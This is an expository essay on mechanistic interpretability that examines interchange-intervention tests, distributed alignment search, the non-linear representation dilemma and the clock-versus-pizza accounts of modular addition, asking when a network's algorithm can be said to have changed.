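*Circuit Condensation* (2026) applies one published algorithm to GPT-2 before and after extra training meant to concentrate a behaviour in a small circuit. The behaviour is completing a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated. In the algorithm, some attention heads suppress the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining one. Patching the suppressing heads had the predicted effect in 64.5% of cases before the training and 93.0% after it. A circuit of similar accuracy in the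 original model reached 73.5%. Patching the name movers had the predicted effect in 99.5% of cases both before and after, so whether the test can detect a difference depends on which variable is patched. The higher score for the suppressing heads is good evidence that the algorithm describes the new model better. Showing that GPT-2 had switched from another algorithm would also require a rival algorithm whose score fell.

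### Learning the map

In the worked example, each variable has its own units. Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small network for logical AND with

$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is above 1.8. If we treat $h_1$ as the first input and patch its value from (1,1) into (0,1), the algorithm predicts "true", since both inputs should now be 1. But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The patch fails because each unit mixes the two inputs, not because the algorithm is wrong. Rotating the pair $(h_1,h_2)$ back by 20 degrees separates the inputs, and patching the first rotated coordinate then gives "true".

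Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions that a variable may occupy. DAS then patches only those dimensions:

$$h=h_b+R\,(R^\top h_s-R^\top h_b)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and the source, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The network runs the remaining layers from $h$, and gradient descent adjusts $R$, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's prediction. DAS is now the usual way to find a map.

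On a network trained for the two-pairs task, distributed alignment search (DAS) found a map with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of units reached only 60%. For a different algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves all comparisons to the last step, IIA never exceeded 55%. DAS also couldn't raise IIA above chance on small networks with random weights, which shows that it can't turn just any structure into the desired algorithm. It could raise IIA above chance when a random network's hidden layer was far larger than the input, so a high score from a very large layer needs to be compared with the score from a network with random weights.

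*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extended version of the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and the paper tested four algorithms that solve this task. Two of them check the price against one or both bounds, and their scores reached Alpaca's own accuracy of 85%. The other two, which use the midpoint of the range or treat the range as a single variable, peaked at about 72%. With a random rotation, the first two would score about 50% and the others about 60%, so 72% is only about 12 points above the baseline.

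A more recent experiment distinguishes two ways of doing calendar arithmetic. To find the month six months after August, a model could move around a circle of 12 months, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to find where Llama-3.1-8B holds the result, and patched it into ordinary addition prompts. If the model worked on the circle, sums of 3 and 15 should look the same, since both mean March. The patched model instead gave different numbers for them, and for the August example it tended to answer 14. It output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never output a month. Even when the model had named the wrong month, patching often produced the correct sum. These results are strong evidence for the second procedure, whereas the model's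 ordinary answers fit both.

### What a pass leaves open

A perfect score covers only the inputs tested. The network for two pairs passes every patching test on inputs of 0 and 1, but gives the wrong answer on (1,0,0.001,0). Neither pair matches, so the algorithm outputs "yes". The network has $p=1$ and $q=0.001$, which makes $y$ about 0.008, so it outputs "no". A tester who never tried nearly equal inputs would miss this error.

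Partial scores are harder to interpret. An IIA of 70% could mean that the network follows the algorithm on some inputs and does something else on others, or that it follows a different algorithm throughout. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the first situation in GPT-2 small on a task of adding three numbers. In many layers, the model represented different partial sums for different inputs, and the paper proposes a combined algorithm that switches between these sums depending on the input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method for finding groups of inputs on which the network follows the algorithm. The method links two inputs if patches between them succeed in both directions, then searches for densely linked sets of inputs.

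The right algorithm may also be missing from the list. DAS follows what *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the "what-then-where" strategy, in which researchers propose an algorithm and then search for it in the network, so they can't find one that nobody proposed. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out another problem, which is that IIA compares only outputs, not the algorithm's variables or the links between them. In the GPT-2 experiment, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the total of all three numbers scored perfectly in every layer, including early ones where the model hadn't added anything yet. Patching enough of a layer carries over everything the model needs to reproduce the source's answer, whether or not the layer contains the total. The full condition also requires the intermediate values to agree.

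One can check whether the dimensions that DAS found for a variable split into parts that store something simpler. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They had found dimensions that perfectly matched the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation split these dimensions into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. So the model had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same check failed to find such a split in the network for two pairs, which suggests that this network does store whether a pair matches.

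A variable can pass this test and still play almost no part in the model's normal computation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses a "carry the one" variable when it adds two-digit numbers. Rotations failed to find a good map, but slightly more flexible linear maps succeeded on the same model. The successful map combined two directions in the activations, one that separated sums with a carry from sums without and one that shifted the answer by ten. Patching along the combined direction therefore changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting both directions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, as the researchers acknowledge, but more likely the map created a connection that the model doesn't normally use. Deleting the directions that DAS finds is therefore a useful addition to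 the test.

A failed test is also ambiguous because the search may have missed a good map, as Wu and colleagues warn. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for differences in how successive versions of a model carry digits. Patching a learned "carry" subspace didn't support any simple account specific to one version, but the paper stresses that this doesn't show the information was absent. So if the old algorithm fails on the new model, that is weak evidence that the algorithm changed until another algorithm passes on the new model, under the same kind of map and after an equally thorough search.

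## If any network can be matched to any algorithm, does the claim say anything?

If a patching test's alignment map can be any function, nearly every algorithm passes on nearly every network, so the test can't show whether the network's algorithm changed. Philosophers faced an earlier form of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### Rocks, walls and programs

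On the simplest account, set out in *Computation in Context* (2024), an object runs a program if we can label its physical states so that the labels always follow one another as the program's states do. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that ordinary objects then run every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so over four seconds it passes through four different states. If we label the first and third A and the other two B, the rock also alternates between A and B. With other labels, it runs a different automaton over the same four seconds.

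*Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* retells John Searle's example of a wall, which contains so many interacting atoms that some pattern among them probably matches the activity of a computer running a word processor. Shagrir mentions an earlier version from the 1970s, Ian Hinckfuss's bucket of water in the sun, which has the functional organization of a human being under suitable labels.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that such labels describe only what the rock happened to do. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to make the right state transitions in situations that didn't arise. This requirement alone is too weak, because one can meet it by adding a dial with a setting for every other way the program could have run. Chalmers therefore also required each of the several components of the program's state to correspond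 to its own part of the object, and the parts to affect one another as the components do. According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, most defenders of computational theories of mind have likewise added constraints. *Computational Implementation* (2016) instead treats physical realization as a basic concept that needs no definition in simpler terms.

Patching seems to meet Chalmers's demands, since it tests parts separately and in situations that no ordinary input produces. But a researcher can still force a match by choosing the parts to fit the algorithm.

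### A relabelling that passes the test

The rival algorithm for the two-pairs task, which computes $D_1=[x_1=x_2]$ but never uses it to reach the final answer $D_2$, shows how. Suppose a system really works this way, and someone claims that it compares each pair and then compares the two results, $B_1$ and $B_2$. Geiger and colleagues show that the claim comes out true if one carves up the system's states as follows:

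$$B_1=D_1,\qquad B_2=[D_1=D_2]$$

On every ordinary input, this gives $B_2$ the right value. If the first pair matches, the final answer is "yes" exactly when the second pair matches, so $B_2$ equals $D_2$. If the first pair doesn't match, $B_2$ is the opposite of $D_2$. The relabelling loses no information, since $D_2$ can be recovered as $[B_1=B_2]$. To patch $B_1$, the tester translates both runs into the new variables, replaces $B_1$ and translates back.

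| Run | $D_1,D_2$ | $B_1,B_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0,0,0,1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| Source (1,0,0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| Base with the source's $B_1$ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | yes |

The patched run gives "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Overwriting $D_1$ directly would have left the answer at "no", but translating back also rewrites $D_2$, so the map compares $B_1$ with $B_2$, which the system itself never does. With this map, all 256 patches of the first comparison succeed, instead of half.

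### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a trick of this kind is almost always available. If the map can be any one-to-one function on each layer, every algorithm for a task passes the patching test on every network that solves the task, under two main conditions. First, different inputs must always produce different activations in every layer. Second, for each possible answer, every layer must have some setting of its activations that produces that answer. The theorem also requires that the network be large enough to fit the algorithm and that the set of possible inputs be countable, as the set of all texts is.

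The map in the proof works like a lookup table. Each input has its own pattern of activations, so the map can give every coordinate a number that identifies the entire input. One number is enough because there are more real numbers than possible texts. The tester can then read any variable off any coordinate, since the input determines the variable's value. A patch combines coordinates from different inputs, and this combination normally never occurs. The map can therefore translate it into any unused activations, and the proof uses ones that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

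The conditions do exclude some networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if rounding is ignored, transformers with random weights almost surely keep all information about the input. A layer of ReLU units can lose some, which is why the crossed algorithm failed on the small two-pairs network under any map. Edit B in the toy network also loses information, because once $x_2$ is disconnected, no map can recover it from the hidden units. "The hidden layer no longer carries $x_2$" is therefore a substantive claim even without any restriction on maps. Such claims are less useful for transformers if their layers keep nearly everything.

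### Untrained models that pass

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as non-linear maps. On a version of the two-pairs task, the rotations used by distributed alignment search (DAS) gave much lower scores in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stores its comparisons. With non-linear maps, scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. Even networks with random weights scored over 80%. But an algorithm that copies the first object before comparing anything stayed near 50% under every map, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough.

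The language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with versions saved throughout training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With non-linear maps, it reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be matched to them, though less accurately after full training than before training began.

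These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model can't complete the sentence, so much of what is needed for the right answer must come from the map, which was trained by gradient descent on a million patches.

The complexity of the map needed for a high score is more informative than the best score itself. The largest model began to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every step, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Saying that a simpler map is now enough is therefore a substantive claim about what training changed, even though some map matched the network to the algorithm at every step.

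### Two free conclusions about change

Suppose someone claims that fine-tuning replaced algorithm A with algorithm B. If the maps are unrestricted and the theorem's conditions hold, both algorithms pass the test on both networks, as long as they give the right outputs. A tester who reports only that A passes on the old network and B on the new one seems to have found a change, while a tester who reports that A passes on both seems to have found none. Both conclusions would have been available whatever the training did.

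Sutter and colleagues provide direct evidence of this with two algorithms that always give the same answers on the same task. For three pairs of objects, let $p$, $q$ and $r$ say whether each pair matches. One algorithm computes $(p \text{ and } q)$ and $(q \text{ and } r)$, then checks whether either is true. The other computes $q$ and $(p \text{ or } r)$, then checks whether both are true. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, training each on its outputs under patching as well as its ordinary outputs. With linear maps, each network scored about 100% on its own algorithm in the layer where it had learned the variables. The first network scored about 75% on the other algorithm, and the second about 65%. With non-linear maps, which are more flexible, these differences almost vanished, so the test could no longer distinguish the two algorithms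 even though the networks had been trained to use different ones.

Allowing too narrow a class of maps causes the opposite error. If each of the algorithm's variables must correspond to its own units, a network can seem to have abandoned its old algorithm when its activations have only rotated. Anyone testing whether the algorithm changed therefore has to state which maps are allowed, and has to choose them before seeing which choice gives the preferred answer.

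### What linear maps assume

The usual choice is to allow only linear maps, which is enough to block the trick with $D_1$ and $D_2$. A patch from the state (1,0) into (0,0) and a patch from (1,1) into (0,1) have the same difference between source and base, so a linear map adds the same amount to $D_2$ in both cases. But the algorithm requires $D_2$ to rise from 0 to 1 in the first case and to fall from 1 to 0 in the second.

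Restricting maps in this way assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. One argument for it is that later layers can easily read information stored this way. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored non-linearly. But they describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's order of magnitude, which a linear map can't separate. Sutter and colleagues add that because networks compute non-linear functions, there is no reason in advance to expect them to store every variable linearly.

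The assumption matters for claims about change because training can alter how a network stores a variable without altering the steps. In ordinary training on the three-pairs task, the linear score for the first algorithm rose in the last two layers and then fell, while the non-linear scores stayed almost perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned the algorithm in a simple form and then moved to a non-linear encoding. A researcher using only linear maps would probably have concluded that the network had abandoned the algorithm, and non-linear maps alone couldn't have ruled that out.

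The non-linear representation dilemma is that linear maps can miss variables that are present, more flexible maps can find variables that are absent, and no accepted principle determines how much flexibility is right. Researchers had the same dispute over probes, classifiers that they train to read a variable from a network's activations, and didn't settle it. One proposal was to report a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. Similarly, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* uses computational complexity to answer the philosophical arguments about rocks and walls. For comparisons, publishing both networks' scores at several levels of map complexity seems better than publishing a single pass or fail.

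### A pass through unrelated directions

Linear maps don't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features*, which found the unused "carry the one" variable in Llama, also describes a simpler case. A language model has a direction $n$ whose value makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. A new neuron $g$ is then added, which is −1 after a masculine subject and 1 after a feminine one. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

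Now suppose the map patches along the direction halfway between $g$ and $n$, and $n$ is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman", since both are singular. Patching from "the woman" into "the man" adds 1 to $g$ and, because the patch runs diagonally, also adds 1 to $n$. That makes $n$ 0.5 and the verb plural. The result looks like evidence that the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. If nothing else in the layer distinguished the genders, the patch would work only after the neuron was added. Someone comparing the model before and after would then conclude that it had gained a new mechanism, although it takes exactly the same steps.

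The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can join them whenever both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to their spread. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. In Pythia-1B, they trained maps to make gender control verb number. Rotations had some effect, and maps only slightly more flexible had a strong effect across layers. This algorithm is implausible, but the carry variable shows that a plausible one can pass in the same way.

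Another way to check for parasites, besides deleting the directions, is to move the activations to many points on the plane that the map uses and record the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the prompts already lay in the region that produces their own verb form. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separates the prompts was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

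### Many explanations of one network

Even without flexible maps, one network can have many perfect explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. The units in each of these could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. The paper also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place one or the other in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

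As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. These networks are tiny, and nobody can list every explanation of a language model. However, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

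One response is that explanations needn't be unique if they let us predict and control behaviour. That is reasonable when the goal is to steer a single model. But it doesn't justify explaining the old model with one circuit and the new model with another, then reporting a difference, because the same procedure could find a "change" between a network and an exact copy. The comparison should test whether the same named algorithm passes on one network and fails on the other. That result would still be informative even though many other algorithms may pass on both.

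### Judging a map by what it predicts

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map that passes, because such a map gives real control over the network, but they deny that every such implementation explains behaviour. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs, or after more training, rather than only how it handles a fixed list. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the proposed algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to compare pairs of shapes and arrows. A map that fits only the original examples gives no reason to expect this.

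The Pythia experiments support this standard. When the test sentences contained names that weren't used to train the map, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised model. On the fully trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear ones fairly well. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which the original test couldn't do. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in another currency.

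But the new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that would affect a memorised map but not the algorithm, as the names do. New examples of the same kind aren't enough, because the test inputs in the three-pairs experiment were new and non-linear maps still made both algorithms pass. For a claim about change, the new inputs should also include some on which the old and new algorithms predict different outputs, if there are any.

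### Keeping the old map

Another safeguard is to fit the map on the old model and apply it unchanged to the new one. The case for this rests on reasoning rather than experiment. Such a map can't have memorised the new model's activations, so if the old algorithm still passes, that is good evidence the new model kept the relevant variables in the same place. The comparison of adjacent and crossed pairs did this by assigning the same units to the first comparison in both networks.

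A failure means less, because the frozen map would also fail if training kept the same algorithm but moved a variable to other units or rotated the layer. The tester should then fit a new map from the same class. If the old algorithm passes with the new map, the variables probably moved. If it still fails, the tester again needs a rival algorithm that passes, preferably one whose frozen map fails on the old model. Freezing is probably most useful after light fine-tuning, when most activations are still similar, and least useful for models trained separately.

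Freezing the map also doesn't detect a spurious match. If the old map joined two unrelated directions and training left both intact, the frozen map would pass on the new model because of the same spurious match. The tester still has to try deleting those directions in both models.

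## Can one difference be a new algorithm at one level and a detail at another?

Even with a fair alignment map, a tester has to decide how much two procedures must differ to count as different algorithms. Researchers disagree about this even for very small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed value called the modulus, as hours do on a clock.

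### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways small transformers do modular addition. Both start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With a modulus of 12, each number is 30 degrees further round than the last, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 4 is at 120 degrees.

The "clock", which Neel Nanda and others had found earlier, adds the two angles. This gives 210 degrees, the position of 7. Because the network works with coordinates and not with angles, it has to multiply:

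$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 3 and 4, the result is the point (−0.87, −0.5), which is at 210 degrees.

The "pizza" averages the two points instead. The average of (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.87) is (−0.25, 0.93), which is at 105 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 210 degrees again. The averages of all pairs that add up to 7 lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the circle into slices.

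| Inputs | Answer | Clock: angle | Pizza: angle of average | Pizza: length of average | Pizza: doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 7 | 210° | 105° | 0.97 | 210° |
| 1, 6 | 7 | 210° | 105° | 0.26 | 210° |
| 8, 11 | 7 | 210° | 285° | 0.71 | 570° = 210° |
| 0, 6 | 6 | 180° | none | 0 | none |
| 1, 7 | 8 | 240° | none | 0 | none |

The last two rows show the pizza's weakness. The numbers 0 and 6 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, which has no direction. The average of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although their sum is different. The network therefore can't use this circle to work out either sum.

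Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite. Their networks also learned several circles with different spacings, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. The frequency $k$ of a circle is how many times the numbers go round it, and the angle between consecutive numbers is $w=360°\times k/n$ for a modulus of $n$. On one circle, the logits for a possible answer $c$ are

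$$\text{clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Both are highest when $c$ is the right answer, but the pizza's logits shrink as the inputs get closer to being opposite.

The pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply its inputs, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as they do in the toy network. Zhong and colleagues treated the doubling of $t$ as a single step and confirmed it by running every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the hidden units carry out that step, as a form of numerical integration. A single step at one level can therefore be a whole procedure at the level below.

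### What separated the two

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, whose heads weight every position equally. The two networks could give the same answers, so the researchers looked for differences in how they computed them.

One test measured whether the logit of the right answer depended on $a-b$, as it does in the pizza algorithm. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with a low score meaning strong dependence. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Another test compared how the logits respond to small changes in each input's vector. A small change to either vector has the same effect if the network only averages them, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the two responses was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

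The researchers also removed all but one of the circles from the constant-attention network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain values of $a-b$. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

To find out what makes a network learn the clock or the pizza, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention the clock. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because attention makes multiplication possible, while the ReLU layers, which gain more from extra width, easily compute absolute values. Some networks may use the clock on some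 circles and the pizza on others. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, so these two algorithms don't cover everything that networks learn.

By Buller's standard of strong equivalence, the clock and the pizza are different algorithms because their intermediate states can't correspond one to one. The clock reaches the same point for 3 + 4 and 1 + 6, but the pizza reaches two points at different distances from the centre.

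### One algorithm behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem gives the conditions under which one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, one can find 3 + 4 modulo 12 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so it must be 3, 7 or 11. Only 7 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

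Placing numbers around a circle can group them in this way. With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 4, consecutive numbers are 120 degrees apart, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 all land on the same point. Numbers can only share a point if the frequency and the modulus share a factor, which is impossible if the modulus is a prime such as 59. With a modulus of 11 and a frequency of 4, for example, no two numbers share a point, but 3 and 8 are within 33 degrees of 0, and 5 and 6 are within 66 degrees. A ReLU unit that computes the cosine of the angle is therefore active for 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8 and inactive for the other numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours an approximate coset.

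According to McCracken and colleagues, the units for each frequency raise the logits of a group of answers that includes the right one. Adding up the logits from several frequencies then gives the right answer the highest total. They treat combining frequencies as the shared algorithm, and the clock and the pizza as two ways of handling a single frequency. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connected points, which programmers can write with different data structures.

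Several results support this account. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer of all three types, nearly every unit's input was close to a cosine of $a$ plus a cosine of $b$ at the same frequency. Across many training settings, the researchers could replace the units with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed an extra term that depends on $a+b$. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, as it did in the trained networks. With a modulus of 66, which has several factors, every type of network learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies.

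The cosets are weaker evidence than the waves and the number of frequencies. By the paper's definition, an approximate coset can be as large as the whole set of numbers, and according to the appendix, any wave-shaped unit satisfies the theorem about cosets. So once we know that the units compute waves, learning that they activate on approximate cosets adds little. But the claim about the whole strategy could be false. Earlier researchers had found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding of the numbers use every available frequency. The number of available frequencies is about half the modulus, far more than the strategy requires.

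McCracken and colleagues call the solution their networks share both a "universal abstract algorithm" and a computational-level solution in Marr's sense. The second label is hard to justify, because Marr's computational level would specify that the network adds two numbers with a given modulus, and perhaps why. Combining evidence from several frequencies is a way of doing this addition, so it belongs to the algorithmic level, even though it leaves out some of the steps. The confusion is understandable, since Marr has only one level for both general strategies and detailed lists of steps.

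### Did the networks really use the clock?

Several of the same researchers later went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They took a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the clock and examined all the first-layer units for one frequency together. If the network had already added the angles, the inputs to these units should have formed a circle. The inputs instead formed a filled disc, nearly identical to the one in a pizza network.

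If each unit receives only a cosine of $a$ plus a cosine of $b$, no combination of those inputs can produce the cosine of $a+b$, which requires multiplication. The researchers then trained hundreds of networks to check whether this description fits. They measured how much the networks differed in the distribution of inputs their units responded to most. Networks with ordinary and constant attention were about 0.03 apart, and both were 0.17 to 0.20 from networks that receive the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of mixing them.

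This is good evidence that the networks called clocks do much of what pizzas do, but it doesn't show that the two are identical. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the test of small changes to the inputs, the results for the two kinds of attention overlapped but were 0.775 apart on the same type of measure, which they label a very strong difference. Some units in the ordinary-attention networks also contained a term that depends directly on $a+b$, so these networks do some multiplication, though apparently not enough to make the clock a good description of the whole first layer.

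The two objections to calling the clock and the pizza different algorithms are separate. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can be very different but call the difference an implementation detail. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues deny that the trained networks differ in the way Zhong and colleagues described. More measurements could settle the second dispute, which is about what the networks do, but not the first, which is about what counts as a detail.

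Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also include the side-by-side networks in their common account, although these keep the two inputs separate and form a doughnut shape instead of a disc. The networks all turn two positions on a circle into the position of the sum, but this nearly restates the task for any network that places numbers on circles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a later study of modular multiplication, cites the pizza as proof that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, but also describes a 2025 result as unifying all the known algorithms for addition. The two statements are consistent if "algorithm" refers to a different level in each.

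### When are two algorithms the same?

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise definition can match how people use the phrase "the same algorithm", so computer science may not have a definition that would settle the matter.

One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The modern version repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 42 by 12 leaves a remainder of 6, and 6 divides 12 exactly, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version is closer to repeated subtraction. Subtracting 12 from 42 repeatedly gives 30, 18 and then 6, and subtracting that 6 from 12 leaves two equal numbers, 6 and 6. This version takes more steps, but a child who can't divide could carry it out. Yet mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm.

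Examining the machine more closely doesn't necessarily help. Suppose someone programs both versions on a very simple computer that represents each number as a row of marks. Such a machine naturally divides by repeated subtraction, so the two versions can become the same program. A complete description of the low-level steps then doesn't show which version the programmer had in mind. A network's weights are also a complete low-level description, and they don't determine which of its higher-level descriptions to compare.

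The answer also depends on why one is asking. Someone running a program on a small device may count two versions as different because one needs more memory, while a mathematician using the method in a proof may care only about the underlying idea.

Even if one person judges every case for one purpose, small differences can add up. Quicksort, a method for sorting a list, divides the list around a chosen element. Some versions use the median of three elements, and switching to the median of five hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But if the number keeps increasing, the program eventually has to find the median of the whole list, which Blass and colleagues describe as practically as hard as sorting it. Each version seems to be the same algorithm as the next, but the first and last seem to be different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues' mixtures of constant and ordinary attention form a similar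 series. Neighbouring networks may differ very little, although those at the two ends behave differently on both tests.

One could reply that a precise definition exists once the level of description is fixed. Udi Boker suggested to Blass and colleagues that two programs are the same algorithm if they have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same transitions. They answered that this is stricter than ordinary usage, because it counts the two versions of Euclid's method as different algorithms and can count a program as a new algorithm when only a variable's name has changed. This is a good objection to treating Boker's definition as what people ordinarily mean, but a weaker one to using such a definition for a particular comparison, provided one says so.

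*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* proposes grouping programs by rules that most people would accept, while admitting that the choice is subjective. It also describes two extreme definitions, one in which every program is its own algorithm and one in which programs are the same algorithm if they compute the same function. Under either, a changed output after fine-tuning would show that the algorithm changed.

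### Comparing networks at a fixed level

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that a definition without a fixed level leads to the second extreme. Any two models that give the same outputs on a task match if each is described as a single step from input to output. One can also build a larger model that runs both and averages their outputs. Each original is then a valid description of the larger model, however different the two originals' steps are. To avoid this, Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as an algorithm at a chosen level of abstraction. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

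Their test, called congruity, doesn't require anyone to know the algorithms. The tester makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then compares internal activations, allowing for linear transformations. If two models share an interpretation, a model should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other model. If $q$ is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, the score is

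$$\text{congruity}=1-|2q-1|$$

The score is 1 if the comparisons split evenly and 0 if a model's own variant is always closer. Earlier experiments showed that networks computing the same function can have very different activations, so the variants are a useful baseline.

Sun and Toneva tested this with networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six solutions by hand and made 100 variants of each, with different sizes and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Four of the solutions sort the list first. One of these sorts it in descending order, adds each number's position, counting from 0, and checks whether the results are all equal. For example, the shorter list 3, 1, 2 becomes 3, 2, 1, and adding the positions 0, 1 and 2 gives 3 each time. The other two look for duplicates, for example by counting how many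 numbers in the list are smaller than each one.

Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. A score of 0.43 means a model's own variant was closer in about 79% of comparisons, so the test could still tell the sorting solutions apart, though much less clearly than it separated sorting from counting. Replacing one sorting solution with another is therefore a new algorithm if one compares every step, but a detail if one compares only the general strategy.

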